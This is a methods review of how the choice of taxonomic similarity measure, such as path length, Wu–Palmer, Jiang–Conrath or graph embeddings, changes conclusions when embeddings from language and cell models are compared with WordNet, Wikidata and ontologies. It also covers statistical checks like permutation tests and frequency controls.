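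Some lists contain too few close pairs to test the finer distinctions. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, measured taxonomic relatedness only with Wu–Palmer and found that this measure did not detectably help predict which words an artificial learner would find hard. Vera cites the small number of pairs within the same broad class as a limitation.

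### Evidence from specialised knowledge bases

The closest published tests within a narrow subject come from biology, but they compare genes rather than concepts. A gene is usually linked to several terms in a knowledge base, so each score for a pair of genes combines many scores for pairs of terms.

The best evidence that narrow lists don't always lower agreement comes from *DOSim*, a software package for a hierarchy of diseases. It was used to compute similarities between 4,045 genes with fifty measures, and the results were closely correlated. Combining several terms per gene may have averaged out some of the differences, so the measures could agree less on individual diseases.

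Agreement was more uneven in the Gene Ontology. *Gene Ontology term overlap as a measure of gene functional similarity* (Mistry and Pavlidis, 2008) compared eleven measures on 100,000 random pairs of mouse genes. One measure counts the terms two genes share, including ancestors. Its Spearman correlation was 0.77 with Resnik, 0.74 with Lin and 0.65 with Jiang–Conrath when gene scores were averaged over pairs of terms. The correlations rose to 0.87, 0.83 and 0.78 when only the best-matching pair was used.

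They also examined why a count of shared terms would agree with information content. A term's information content had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with its number of ancestors, but 0.68 with its number of descendants. The term "viral reproduction" is an exception. It has 157 terms below it but a high information content of 9.3, because few mouse genes have that annotation. This term would be fairly general by intrinsic information content, but it is very specific by annotation counts.

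Different measures on the same branch of the Gene Ontology can correlate quite differently with the same outside data. *An improved method for functional similarity analysis of genes* compares several measures with gene-expression data, which record how active each gene is. For the branch that describes parts of the cell, the Pearson correlation was 0.42 for Resnik, 0.37 for Lin and 0.22 for Jiang–Conrath. Excluding annotations that software assigned automatically left Resnik at 0.42 but raised Lin to 0.41 and Jiang–Conrath to 0.29.

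Converting Jiang–Conrath distances into similarities affects Pearson's correlation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The three measures ranked in the same order in the other two branches, biological processes and molecular functions. *Metrics for GO based protein semantic similarity* also ranks Resnik first, Lin second and Jiang–Conrath last, but by how strongly their scores respond to differences in protein sequence similarity.

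## Which conclusions about models change with the measure

A researcher who compares embeddings with a knowledge base may conclude that the two share some structure, that one model or layer matches the knowledge base better than another, that a model represents one domain better than another, or that the match has a certain size. Some of these conclusions are much more likely than others to change with the measure.

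Few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, directly test whether conclusions about models change with the distance measure. A direct test must score the same models against at least two distances computed from the same knowledge base. Guo and Henao (2026) ran one in *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, but for models of cells rather than words. Much of the other evidence comes from studies that changed the reference along with something else, or that used one measure and reported enough to work out what another could have shown.

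### Whether any structure is shared

In 2023, Christiansen and colleagues tested 21 language models from four families against three sets of Wikidata vectors, made with BigGraph, TransE and ComplEx. They fitted a linear map from each model's word vectors to the Wikidata vectors, then counted how often the correct Wikidata vector was among the 50 nearest to a mapped word vector. The models are small and old by current standards, but comparing models against three sets of reference vectors is still unusual. The table gives the share of correct retrievals for the largest model in each family, on common English words and on place names.

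| Model | Words | BigGraph | TransE | ComplEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada-002 (GPT family) | common | 0.276 | 0.651 | 0.478 |
| | places | 0.373 | 0.465 | 0.367 |
| OPT-6.7B | common | 0.203 | 0.529 | 0.444 |
| | places | 0.299 | 0.382 | 0.325 |
| BERT-base | common | 0.239 | 0.508 | 0.393 |
| | places | 0.350 | 0.359 | 0.322 |
| Pythia-6.9B | common | 0.126 | 0.235 | 0.228 |
| | places | 0.190 | 0.204 | 0.188 |

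For common words there were 4,000 candidates, so random guessing would succeed 1.25% of the time. Even the lowest figure, 12.6% for Pythia with BigGraph, is ten times that, so the claim that these models share some structure with Wikidata holds for all three references.

Such a claim could fail in principle. If two references correlate at 0.89, embeddings that score 0.40 on one can score slightly below zero on the other. This would require the embeddings to match the first reference only where it differs from the second, which seems unlikely for path length and Wu–Palmer because they mostly agree. It is more plausible when the first reference is Jiang–Conrath with corpus counts, because the whole match might then come from word frequency.

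*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Nava and Wyart, makes a more specific claim about shared structure. It predicts that the main directions in a model's embeddings separate the broad branches of WordNet first and the finer ones later, and that word co-occurrence is enough to produce this pattern. The statistic it uses for words i and j is

$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

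where P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that both words occur within a short stretch of text, and P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub> is what that probability would be by chance. The statistic is 0 when the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it can't exceed 2.

The average similarity between two words' embeddings falls roughly exponentially with d, the number of edges between the words in WordNet. For a taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart use the curve 1.967e<sup>−1.235d</sup>, which gives 0.57 for one edge, 0.17 for two, 0.014 for four and 0.001 for six. They treat these values as a table of dot products and compute its eigenvectors, the directions along which the concepts spread out most. In their example, the first eigenvector is nearly constant, the second separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

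To test the prediction, they sampled subtrees from WordNet, each with 15 concepts and two children for every concept above the bottom level. They measured how closely the leading directions of the embeddings matched the predicted ones. Vectors from word2vec and from Gemma 2B both matched far better than vectors with shuffled labels. The Gemma result is the stronger evidence, because they built the word2vec vectors directly from the co-occurrence table they had fitted the curve to.

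This conclusion should hold under most measures. The proof that broad splits come before fine ones requires only that the values be positive and decrease with distance, so 1/(1 + d) would give the same order as the exponential. The proof that each direction either follows depth or contrasts the two sides of a single split requires even less, only that the values stay the same when the two halves below a node are swapped. In these regular subtrees, Wu–Palmer and information content calculated from the shape of the taxonomy meet this condition. Information content calculated from corpus counts generally does not, because one half usually contains more frequent words than the other.

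For the same reason, the result doesn't help much in choosing between path length and Wu–Palmer. The curve also suggests why distant pairs are hard to rank. The predicted value drops by 0.15 between two edges and four, but only by 0.013 between four and six, so a little noise can change the order of distant pairs. The measures also disagree most on these pairs.

### Fitting a map to the distances

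RSA compares the distances a model's embeddings already have with those in the knowledge base. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, instead looked for a linear map that would make the distances match. They adapted Hewitt and Manning's method for parse trees to the nouns of WordNet. If h<sub>i</sub> and h<sub>j</sub> are a model's vectors for two nouns and d<sub>ij</sub> is the path length between them, they chose the map B that minimises

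$$\sum_{i,j}\Big|\,\lVert (h_i-h_j)B\rVert^2-d_{ij}\Big|.$$

The mapped vectors had 200 coordinates. At each model's best layer, the Spearman correlation between mapped distances and path lengths was 0.29 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.41 for Llama 2 13B, measured on nouns held out from the fitting.

Fitting changes the question from whether a model's embeddings are organised like WordNet to whether WordNet's distances can be recovered from some part of them. A model could score poorly on the first and well on the second if, for example, grammar and word frequency dominate its distances and the taxonomy is encoded in only a few directions. A high fitted score therefore doesn't show that concepts close in WordNet are close in the original embeddings.

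When a map is fitted to the embeddings, the measure is both the target of the fit and the standard for the score. Switching from path length to Jiang–Conrath therefore produces a new map, which may use a different part of the same embeddings. One model could then score well on both measures even if the two distance matrices had little in common.

With enough coordinates, a linear map can match almost any target on the items used to fit it, so only held-out items can show whether it has found real structure. If the five example concepts had vectors with five independent coordinates, one map could reproduce their path lengths exactly and another their Jiang–Conrath distances. The two-coordinate vectors are more restrictive. Chair and car differ by (0, 3) and dog and owl by (0, 2), so every linear map that doesn't shrink both differences to zero keeps chair and car farther apart than dog and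 owl, whereas path length puts dog and owl farther apart.

This also complicates comparisons between models. Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 coordinates per vector and Llama 2 13B has 5,120, so the map for the larger model has two and a half times as many adjustable numbers. The extra numbers could account for part of the gap between 0.29 and 0.41.

Orhan and colleagues call their own choice of shortest-path distance questionable, noting that a model may not need to represent the distance from "dog" to "river" as precisely as the distance from "dog" to "cat". They therefore repeated the analysis with a second map, fitted to recover the links regardless of the distances. This map recovered the graph's structure better, and the structure emerged over training in a similar way, so their account of how it emerges doesn't rest on path length alone.

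In one of their controls, models trained on music or environmental sounds scored in the same range against WordNet as models trained on recorded speech, which reached about 0.1. "Dog" and "hunting dog" sound partly alike and are also close in WordNet, so a model can get some of the distances right from sound alone. Changing the measure would probably not have revealed this problem, because most measures put "hunting dog" near "dog", and similarity in sound would raise the score under those too.

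### Whether one model matches better than another

Christiansen and colleagues' main claim was that larger models match Wikidata better. They tested each reference embedding in 32 settings, which combined four model families, two ways of fitting the map, and four cut-offs for counting a retrieval as correct (the nearest 1, 10, 20 or 50 vectors). In each setting, they fitted a straight line to the results against model size. The line sloped upward in 31 of the 32 settings for BigGraph, 31 for TransE and 28 for ComplEx.

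That is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on one graph embedding, though weaker than 96 separate tests would be. The four cut-offs use the same ranked lists, so each reference provides only eight distinct combinations of family and map. The exceptions were all in the GPT and BERT families. With one of the two fitting methods, retrieval fell sharply for some of the largest models. Christiansen and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in the extra coordinates. It suggests that the trend depended on the fitting method at least as much as on the choice of reference.

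Comparisons between model families are less reliable. The six lists tested were common words, places, people's names, and three groups of words sorted by number of meanings. Ada-002 came first on all six lists with all three references, and Pythia-6.9B came last in 17 of the 18 combinations of list and reference. But on every list, the order of OPT-6.7B and BERT-base depended on the reference.

On common words, BERT-base scores higher than OPT-6.7B with BigGraph (0.239 to 0.203), but OPT-6.7B scores higher with ComplEx (0.444 to 0.393). With 4,000 test words, either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher using only BigGraph would have concluded that BERT-base, with 110 million parameters, organises common words more like Wikidata than OPT-6.7B does with 6.7 billion.

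Differences in the source graph, vector length and compression could also be the cause, besides the graph embedding method. The BigGraph vectors came from a full 2019 release of Wikidata and had 200 coordinates. The TransE and ComplEx vectors came from Wikidata5m, a smaller version, and had 512. The fitting method used for these figures requires vectors of equal length, so Christiansen and colleagues compressed the language models' vectors to 200 coordinates for BigGraph and 512 for the others. OPT-6.7B has much longer vectors than BERT-base, so it may have lost more information in the compression.

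TransE and ComplEx are a cleaner comparison because they share the training graph, the software and the number of coordinates. For words with a single meaning, BERT-base still scores higher than OPT-6.7B with TransE (0.785 to 0.748) and lower with ComplEx (0.578 to 0.590), though the ComplEx difference is small enough to be noise.

Guo and Henao tested six models that turn a cell's gene activity into a vector. They computed two distances between cell types from the Cell Ontology, which arranges the types by "is a subtype of" links. The first is the length of the path through the two types' lowest common ancestor. The second comes from a random walk with restart, which moves between linked cell types but has a fixed chance of jumping back to its starting point at each step. Cell types that the walk visits often count as close to the starting point.

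Their own model, scOntoFM, beat the other five with both distances in most of the nine tissues they tested. Its lead with path length is unsurprising, since part of its training rewarded it for ranking distances between cells in the same order as path length does. Its lead with the random walk is more informative because it suggests that the model learned more than the peculiarities of path length, but the test is not independent, since both distances come from the same graph.

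scOntoFM and a rival, SCimilarity, got nearly equal results (0.7958 and 0.7960) on a standard score that uses no ontology distances. This score measures whether cells of the same type cluster together and cells from different experiments mix. When Guo and Henao removed the part of the training that aligned distances with the ontology, the clustering score rose and the match with path length fell substantially. So whether scOntoFM counts as the better model depends more on whether the test uses ontology distances than on which of the two distances it uses.

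*OC-Distill* (2026) varied the measure used to pretrain a model that predicts risks in intensive care. The model is pretrained to reflect the similarity of diagnosis codes. The standard version measures this similarity by the overlap between two codes' paths to the root, which correlates highly with the Resnik and Jiang–Conrath measures and most highly with path length. The developers also pretrained the model with these other measures and compared the resulting predictions. This comparison helps in choosing a training signal, but it doesn't show how the ranking of finished models would change with the reference measure.

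### Whether two models match equally well

Qin and colleagues compared each of seven language models with a version trained further on images and text. Against WordNet path similarity, all fourteen models scored between 0.38 and 0.43, and no model differed from its counterpart by more than 0.01. They concluded from this lack of a difference that training on images does little to change taxonomic knowledge.

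A tie on one reference could hide a difference on another. Fortunately, they also correlated the two models in each pair with each other, which limits how large a hidden difference could be. If the two models' matrices have a correlation of t, their scores on any reference whatsoever can differ by at most

$$\sqrt{2(1-t)}.$$

For five of the seven pairs, t was 0.99, so the largest possible difference is about 0.14. If the new reference also correlates at 0.89 with path similarity, the limit falls to about 0.06. An ordinary WordNet measure is therefore unlikely to show a large difference in any of these five pairs.

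The result is less certain for the other two pairs. Qwen2.5 and its vision-trained version had a correlation of 0.95, and Qwen2 and Molmo had 0.96. With a reference that has a correlation of 0.89 with path similarity, the RSA scores of the Qwen2.5 pair could differ by up to 0.15. Vision training also helped these two pairs most on the question-answering task that Qin and colleagues wanted to explain. Their tied RSA scores are therefore weakest as evidence for the pairs where a difference would matter most.

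Images often show a car on a road, so vision training could bring the words "car" and "road" closer together without changing how the model represents kinds of vehicle. Path similarity over "is a kind of" links would largely miss such a change, so a measure that uses all relations might be worth trying on such pairs.

Two results that don't use distance in WordNet also support the conclusion about taxonomic knowledge. Qin and colleagues asked the models questions such as whether a cat is a feline, and counted an answer as correct only if the model also rejected four wrong categories. In most pairs, the two models performed about equally well. Qin and colleagues also measured how much closer a word's embedding was to its true category than to wrong ones. They report significance tests for six pairs, and only the Qwen2.5 pair showed a clear difference, with the vision-trained model separating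 true from wrong categories slightly less well.

They did find a difference in the vectors that the models compute for whole questions. Their RSA used the unembedding, which has one fixed vector per token, so studying a different embedding may reveal more here than changing the WordNet distance.

### Whether a model knows one domain better

With BigGraph, all four models in the table from Christiansen and colleagues do better on places than on common words, but with TransE and ComplEx the order reverses for all four. OPT-6.7B, for example, scores 0.10 higher on places with BigGraph, but 0.15 higher on common words with TransE and 0.12 higher with ComplEx.

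The models are the same in each column, so the reversal must come from the Wikidata vectors or from how the models' vectors were compressed to fit them, not from what the models encode about places. The lists of places and common words may also differ in length, and a match is more likely to fall among the nearest 50 vectors in a shorter list. That could favour one domain overall, but it can't explain the reversal if each list was the same for all three references.

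Besides these levels, Christiansen and colleagues considered how retrieval changed with model size. Retrieval improved with size in every setting for places, in 94% of settings for common words and in 92% for names, and they suggested that language models might represent some concepts better than others. But the improvement was steepest for common words. Which domain the models appear to learn best therefore depends on the statistic as well as the reference.

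Comparing words by their number of meanings gave a more stable result. For all four models and all three references, retrieval was best for words with one meaning, worse for words with two or three, and worst for words with four or more. This order is expected with any reference, because an ambiguous word has a single vector in the model but several meanings that could match different Wikidata items.

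Comparing domains within WordNet carries a similar risk. Huang and colleagues found that AlexNet matched Wu–Palmer much better on living things than on artefacts. This may mean that the network organises living things better, or that WordNet's biological categories track visual similarity better than its artefact categories do. In the extreme case where every artefact was a direct child of one node, path length would put all pairs of artefacts at the same distance, and the comparison could not detect anything a model had learned about the differences between them.

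Comparing two models on the same domain is safer than comparing one model's results across domains. Both models are then compared against the same part of the reference, so a defect there is less likely to favour one of them.

### How large the match is

Of all the conclusions about models, the size of a match changes most with the measure. OPT-6.7B retrieves the correct vector for 20% of common words with BigGraph, 53% with TransE and 44% with ComplEx. Christiansen and colleagues emphasised that their best model retrieved more than six words in ten, and called this strong evidence of human-like concept organisation. That figure comes from TransE, and the same model retrieves fewer than three in ten with BigGraph.

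Even with one reference, such numbers depend on the test. OPT-6.7B's score with BigGraph is 0.20 for common words as a whole, but 0.60, 0.49 and 0.39 for the three groups sorted by number of meanings. All three groups score higher than the full list, presumably because each has fewer candidates to choose from. (The RSA scores from the same study are no easier to interpret, because they are uncentred cosines, which can be high for unrelated tables.)

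Correlations have the same problem. Qin and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.43 between Vicuna's embeddings and path-based distances in WordNet, without fitting a map. Orhan and colleagues report 0.41 for Llama 2 13B, a larger model, even though they fitted a map, which should raise the score. The two studies used different lists of nouns and took the embeddings from different parts of the models, so the numbers don't show which model captures more of WordNet's structure. Within Qin and colleagues' study, Vicuna leads the text-only Qwen2.5 by 0.04. Even that lead would be certain to hold under a new reference correlated at 0.89 with the original only if the two models' matrices had a correlation above 0.996 with each other.

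Papadimitriou and Prince recommend using correlations with their simple grammatical references only to compare hypotheses or stages of training, not as absolute measures of how strongly a model encodes something. They also include a random grouping of words as a baseline. The advice applies equally to WordNet distances.

Averaging before correlating can produce a much higher correlation, because it removes the scatter among pairs at the same distance. In an atlas of human cells, Guo and Henao found that the average difference in gene activity between cell types rose with each of the first ten path lengths in the Cell Ontology, with a Pearson correlation of 0.91. Over individual pairs of cell types in nine other datasets, the correlation was 0.41. The smooth decay of co-occurrence with path length in WordNet is also a curve of averages, so it does not imply that path length predicts co-occurrence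 well for individual pairs.

Changing the measure can change the size of a relationship while leaving its shape nearly the same. The clearest example comes from proteins. In *Metrics for GO based protein semantic similarity*, Pesquita and colleagues took 618,146 pairs of proteins and compared the similarity of their functions, as recorded in the Gene Ontology, with the similarity of their sequences. They averaged the results and fitted a curve for each measure. When they matched each term of one protein with its most similar term in the other, the curves for Resnik, Lin and Jiang–Conrath had nearly the same shape. But over the full range of one measure of sequence similarity, functional similarity rose by 0.55 for Resnik, 0.47 for Lin and 0.28 for Jiang–Conrath, on a scale from 0 to 1.

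The conversion of Jiang–Conrath into a similarity probably explains part of this gap. With information content rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the formula was

$$1+IC(s)-\frac{IC(a)+IC(b)}{2}.$$

Two general terms that share only the root and have an information content of 0.2 each get a similarity of 0.8 from this Jiang–Conrath formula and 0 from Resnik and Lin. Unrelated proteins with such terms therefore start with high scores, which have less room to rise. A smaller rise doesn't by itself mean that Jiang–Conrath ranks the pairs worse, because compressing a scale doesn't change their order.

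The way of combining terms had a greater effect on the shape. When Pesquita and colleagues averaged over all pairs of terms instead, functional similarity fell among the proteins with the most similar sequences. Two proteins with the same two unrelated functions score only 0.5 this way, because the average also includes comparisons between the two different functions. A researcher using this average would have concluded that, above a certain point, functions become less similar as sequences become more similar.

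With the better rule, all three measures showed a second rise in functional similarity among proteins with very similar sequences. The rise disappeared when Pesquita and colleagues excluded annotations that software had assigned automatically. They suspect it was circular, because such software often infers a protein's function from its resemblance to one whose function is known. The three measures agreed on the rise because they all used the same annotations, so comparing them could not have revealed the problem.

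## How to choose a measure and test the choice

The choice should start from the claim about the model, because each measure makes a different prediction about which concepts should be close.

| Claim about the embeddings | Measure that fits it |
|---|---|
| Concepts joined by fewer links in the taxonomy are closer | Path length |
| Concepts are closer if their shared category is deep in the tree relative to the concepts themselves | Wu–Palmer |
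| Concepts are closer if their shared category is specific, with few kinds below it | Lin or Jiang–Conrath with intrinsic information content |
| Concepts are closer if their shared category is one that people rarely mention | Lin or Jiang–Conrath with corpus counts |
| Entities with similar connections of every kind are closer | Graph embedding |

Corpus counts suit only claims in which word frequency plays a part, for instance that a model reflects how often people encounter each category.

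Many claims are too vague to match just one row of the table. For example, "the model has learned the taxonomy" fits the first three rows equally well. For such claims, path length is a reasonable main measure because it adds the fewest assumptions, and intrinsic information content can serve as a check. Using Wu–Palmer also requires assuming that depth measures specificity in the relevant part of the knowledge base.

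### One measure, all of them, or an average

If a researcher fixes one measure before seeing any scores, there is only one test, and its p-value needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The drawback is that readers can't tell whether another measure would have given a different answer, and the researcher may have picked a poor one.

Reporting every measure solves that problem. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does this, although its references don't come from a knowledge base. It compares each layer of a language model with five similarity matrices over one vocabulary, two from behavioural tasks and three from other models. Readers then have to decide what to believe when the references disagree, and each extra test adds a chance of a false positive. With five independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be significant by luck. This raises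 the risk of a false claim if one significant result is enough to support it, but not if all five are required.

Brust and Denzler scaled each of their five WordNet measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them, reasoning that each had its merits and no single one would be representative. The averaged matrix had a correlation of 0.23 with the visual similarity of the image classes, compared with 0.17 for a baseline that recorded only whether two classes were identical.

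An average is harder to interpret because it corresponds to no single hypothesis. Its weights are also partly accidental. Two of the five measures were forms of path length, one converted by 1/(1 + d) and the other subtracted from a constant. In the five-concept example, with each concept also paired with itself, scaling puts the first form between 0 and 0.22 for pairs of different concepts and the second between 0 and 0.67. The second form therefore has three times the influence, although both contain the same information. Averaging ranks would fix this, but near-duplicate measures would still get extra weight. These problems matter little when the measures agree at 0.89, as these five did, but they would matter if the average included a corpus-based Jiang–Conrath matrix.

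The best policy seems to be to name one main measure in advance and report the others as secondary results.

### A comparison fixed in advance

For example, Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether models separate numbers with different digit counts, such as 9 and 10, more than the difference in value would suggest. Cacioli publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, then compared five theoretical matrices with the internal vectors of six models from five families.

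The first matrix used the difference between the logarithms of two numbers. The second added 1 to this difference whenever the numbers had different digit counts. Of the other three, one multiplied the logarithmic distance by a factor for such pairs, another used only digit count, and the last used the plain numerical difference. The first two were the main comparison in the registered plan.

For the numbers from 4 to 20, the second matrix had a higher Spearman correlation than the first in every layer that counted towards the main test, in all six models. The average gain ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 across models. For numbers around 100, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. In a regression for the smaller numbers, crossing the boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance in distance, depending on the model.

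The controls make this more convincing. With a false boundary at 15, the plain logarithmic matrix fitted better in all six models. It also fitted better on average for temperatures on either side of the line between "cold" and "hot", where the number of digits does not change. A false boundary at 150 gave small gains of 0.01 to 0.04, so it was a less clean control.

Cacioli did not tune the added constant, so the gains can't come from fitting it to the data. But the constant is large enough to put every pair that crosses the boundary farther apart than any pair that doesn't. A constant of 10 would have given the same ranks, and therefore the same Spearman correlations. The test therefore supports an ordering of the pairs but provides little evidence about the size of the boundary effect.

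The registered plan also set conditions for abandoning a test. Four capable models picked the larger of two numbers at least 99.9% of the time, which left no room for differences in accuracy, so Cacioli declared the hypotheses about accuracy untestable. A WordNet study could register its main pair of measures, the value of any constant (such as k in wpath), and how it will treat concepts that a measure can't handle.

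### Picking the best-scoring measure afterwards

Suppose five references fit a model equally well, but each score contains some error because the researcher used a sample of concepts. The highest of the five will usually be one whose error happened to be positive. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ and have a correlation of c with one another, the best score will exceed the true value on average by

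$$1.16\,\sigma\sqrt{1-c}.$$

With σ = 0.04 and c = 0.5, the bias is 0.03, nearly as large as Vicuna's 0.04 lead over Qwen2.5 in Qin and colleagues' results. The bias is smaller when the references are similar, because their errors are then strongly correlated.

A larger sample reduces this bias, but a second problem remains if some references actually fit the model better than others. The best score then shows only that some rule for turning links into distances matches the model, which is a weaker claim than that the model matches WordNet. Choosing the best reference separately for each model is worse, because the models are then scored against different standards.

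Schütt and colleagues suggest choosing a reference from the data by treating the whole set of references as one flexible model and cross-validating it. With 100 concepts, the researcher could make five groups of 20. Each round would pick the best reference using the pairs among 80 concepts and score it on the pairs among the other 20. Each round leaves out pairs with one concept in each set, so the five rounds test only 950 of the 4,950 pairs. The result therefore depends on how the concepts are grouped, so it helps to repeat the process with several random groupings.

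### Checks on the result

All the references should use the same nodes and the same pairs. If a concept has an infinite Jiang–Conrath distance because it never occurs in the corpus, the researcher should drop it from every matrix, not just the Jiang–Conrath one. The researcher should also publish the correlations between the references on the study's own list of concepts, since agreement may differ considerably on another list. Readers can use these correlations to work out how far a score could move under another measure.

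To test whether a match could be due to chance, the researcher can shuffle the concept labels of one matrix, recompute the score, and repeat this thousands of times. Nili and colleagues describe this stimulus-label randomisation test, which is also called a Mantel test. Shuffling labels moves whole rows and columns together, which preserves the dependence between pairs that share a concept, whereas shuffling individual entries would destroy it. With path length, the five concepts in the example allow only 30 distinct arrangements of the labels, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/30, or 0.033. The match reaches that minimum because the true arrangement scores highest.

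A researcher who picks the best of several references should also record the best score among them for each shuffle. This corrects the p-value for the selection, but the score itself remains too high.

Beating chance is weak evidence, however. Schütt and colleagues warn that even very different representations tend to correlate positively, because physically very similar things tend to be similar in all of them. A stricter test shuffles labels only within broad categories, which keeps the division between organisms and artefacts but scrambles the finer structure. In the example, this shuffling lowers the correlation with path length only from 0.83 to an average of 0.80, so the broad division accounts for almost all of the match.

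Error bars should come from resampling concepts rather than pairs. A list of 100 concepts has 4,950 pairs, but each concept appears in 99 of them, so one odd embedding can affect 99 pairs. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.014 for a correlation near zero, which is too small. To resample concepts, the researcher draws 100 from the list with replacement, recomputes the score, and repeats. Some concepts will be drawn more than once, producing about 50 pairs that compare a concept with itself. Schütt and colleagues leave these out, as they do the diagonal of the distance matrix. To compare two measures or two models, the researcher computes the difference between their scores in each resample.

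Schütt and colleagues simulated a test that did not account for the sampling of items. Two models were equally good over a large pool of stimuli, but the test compared them on a small sample and treated it as the whole pool. With 40 simulated subjects, the test wrongly showed one model to be better in 60% of cases, and the rate rose with the number of subjects. Adding subjects made the estimate more precise, but only for that sample of stimuli. Adding training runs to a study of embeddings would probably have the same effect if the word list stayed fixed.

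Graph embeddings still need several runs with different seeds. Five, the number Méroué and colleagues used, is a sensible minimum. Tuning the embedding for link prediction doesn't remove this need, because in their tests the settings with the best link-prediction scores were not consistently more stable than those with middling scores. Voting across runs made the predicted links more consistent, but it doesn't apply to distances, which the researcher has to average instead.

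### Removing word frequency

To remove frequency from a match, the researcher can compute a partial correlation. If D is the embedding matrix, R the reference and F a table of frequency distances, it is

$$\rho_{DR\cdot F}=\frac{\rho_{DR}-\rho_{DF}\,\rho_{RF}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{DF}^2)(1-\rho_{RF}^2)}}.$$

One way to build F is to take the absolute difference between two words' log frequencies, as *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) does. For 40 German nouns, the correlation between this table and the embedding distances was 0.17 and 0.19 for two versions of BERT, under 0.1 for two older kinds of word vector, and 0 for GPT-2.

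A table of differences in log frequency shows whether words of similar frequency lie close together, but it misses the main effect of frequency on Jiang–Conrath distances, which the sum IC(a) + IC(b) captures. In the five-concept example, the embeddings have a correlation of 0.31 with the Jiang–Conrath distances. Controlling for the difference in log frequency raises the correlation to only 0.35, while controlling for the sum raises it to 0.81. The embeddings barely reflect frequency, so the frequency effect in the Jiang–Conrath distances had hidden most of the match. If a model does place rare words far from everything else, controlling for the sum would usually lower the score. Controlling for both the differences and the sums is safest.

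Iaia and colleagues also removed frequency from the vectors before computing distances. They fitted a regression to predict each word's embedding from its frequency, then subtracted the prediction. This directly shows the distances without frequency, but it removes only linear effects.

### Taxonomy against experience and text

Partial correlations can also distinguish between rival theories of meaning. In *The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing*, Fernandino and Conant (2023) used them to explain semantic priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after seeing a related one. In two sessions about a week apart, 31 people decided whether strings of letters were real words. Each of 210 nouns appeared once per session, after a different prime, and the difference in response time measured the priming effect.

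One study compared ten models of word similarity. Three were taxonomic (WordNet and two simple sets of categories), five were based on patterns of word use in text, and two on ratings of how people experience things through the senses, movement and emotion. All ten predicted the average priming effects, with correlations above 0.34, so testing any one model alone would have seemed to support the theory behind it.

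The partial correlations distinguished between the theories. None of the taxonomic or text-based models significantly predicted priming after controlling for the more detailed experiential model, which has 48 features. The experiential model still had a partial correlation of 0.19 with priming after controlling for all eight of the others together. Fernandino and Conant also built a model from human ratings of 12 features with no clear link to major brain systems. It did much worse, so the use of human ratings alone doesn't explain the experiential models' success.

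Fernandino and Conant tested three WordNet similarity measures against their priming data (path length, Leacock–Chodorow and Wu–Palmer) and kept Wu–Palmer because it correlated best. They had also used Wu–Palmer, along with a text-based measure, to choose the primes. Both decisions probably helped the taxonomic theory, so they can't explain why it lost the comparison. If it had won, choosing the measure by its fit to the data would have been a serious weakness.

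Path length and Leacock–Chodorow were separate candidates here, even with a rank correlation, because each prediction was the difference between a noun's similarities to its two primes, and the ranking of those differences depends on the formula. If one noun's primes are 2 and 4 edges away and another's are 6 and 12, path length gives the second noun the larger difference (6 against 2), 1/(1 + d) gives it the smaller one (0.07 against 0.13), and Leacock–Chodorow makes them equal.

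Partial correlation can only remove the information that the control matrix measures accurately. If WordNet poorly measures the categories people use, some taxonomic information remains after controlling for it and may inflate the experiential model's correlation. The two simple category models reduce this worry because they don't depend on WordNet's structure and led to the same conclusion.

### Whether human ratings should decide

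One objection is that researchers could simply choose the measure that agrees best with human similarity ratings.

The measure that best predicts ratings depends on which set of ratings is used. In *Sensorimotor distance*, Wingfield and Connell (2022) compared Jiang–Conrath distance in WordNet with three other measures, based respectively on word use, feature lists and sensory experience, using only the word pairs that all four covered. Jiang–Conrath was the strongest predictor of the SimLex ratings but the weakest for MEN, and adding it did not improve the best model of WordSim. Word use was the strongest predictor for both MEN and WordSim, but the best model of SimLex did not need it.

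Wingfield and Connell argue that similarity is meaningful only "in a certain respect". An alligator and a monster give people similar sensory experiences, but in WordNet the path between them runs through the root. Neither comparison is wrong, because similarity ratings show what people find similar, while the knowledge base records which things are kinds of which. A measure chosen to fit the ratings may therefore be a worse guide to whether a model has learned the taxonomy. Fernandino and Conant likewise treat similarity ratings as one measure among several rather than "as the gold standard".

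If the claim is that a model organises concepts as people do, human judgements are the right standard and can serve directly as the reference matrix. Iaia and colleagues built one for their 40 nouns by asking 40 people to pick the odd one out of three words. Covering every triplet took 9,880 judgements, and would take 161,700 for 100 nouns. WordNet is a practical substitute on that scale, and it makes sense to choose the measure by its agreement with human judgements on a sample of the same concepts, as long as the sample includes distant pairs as well as close ones.
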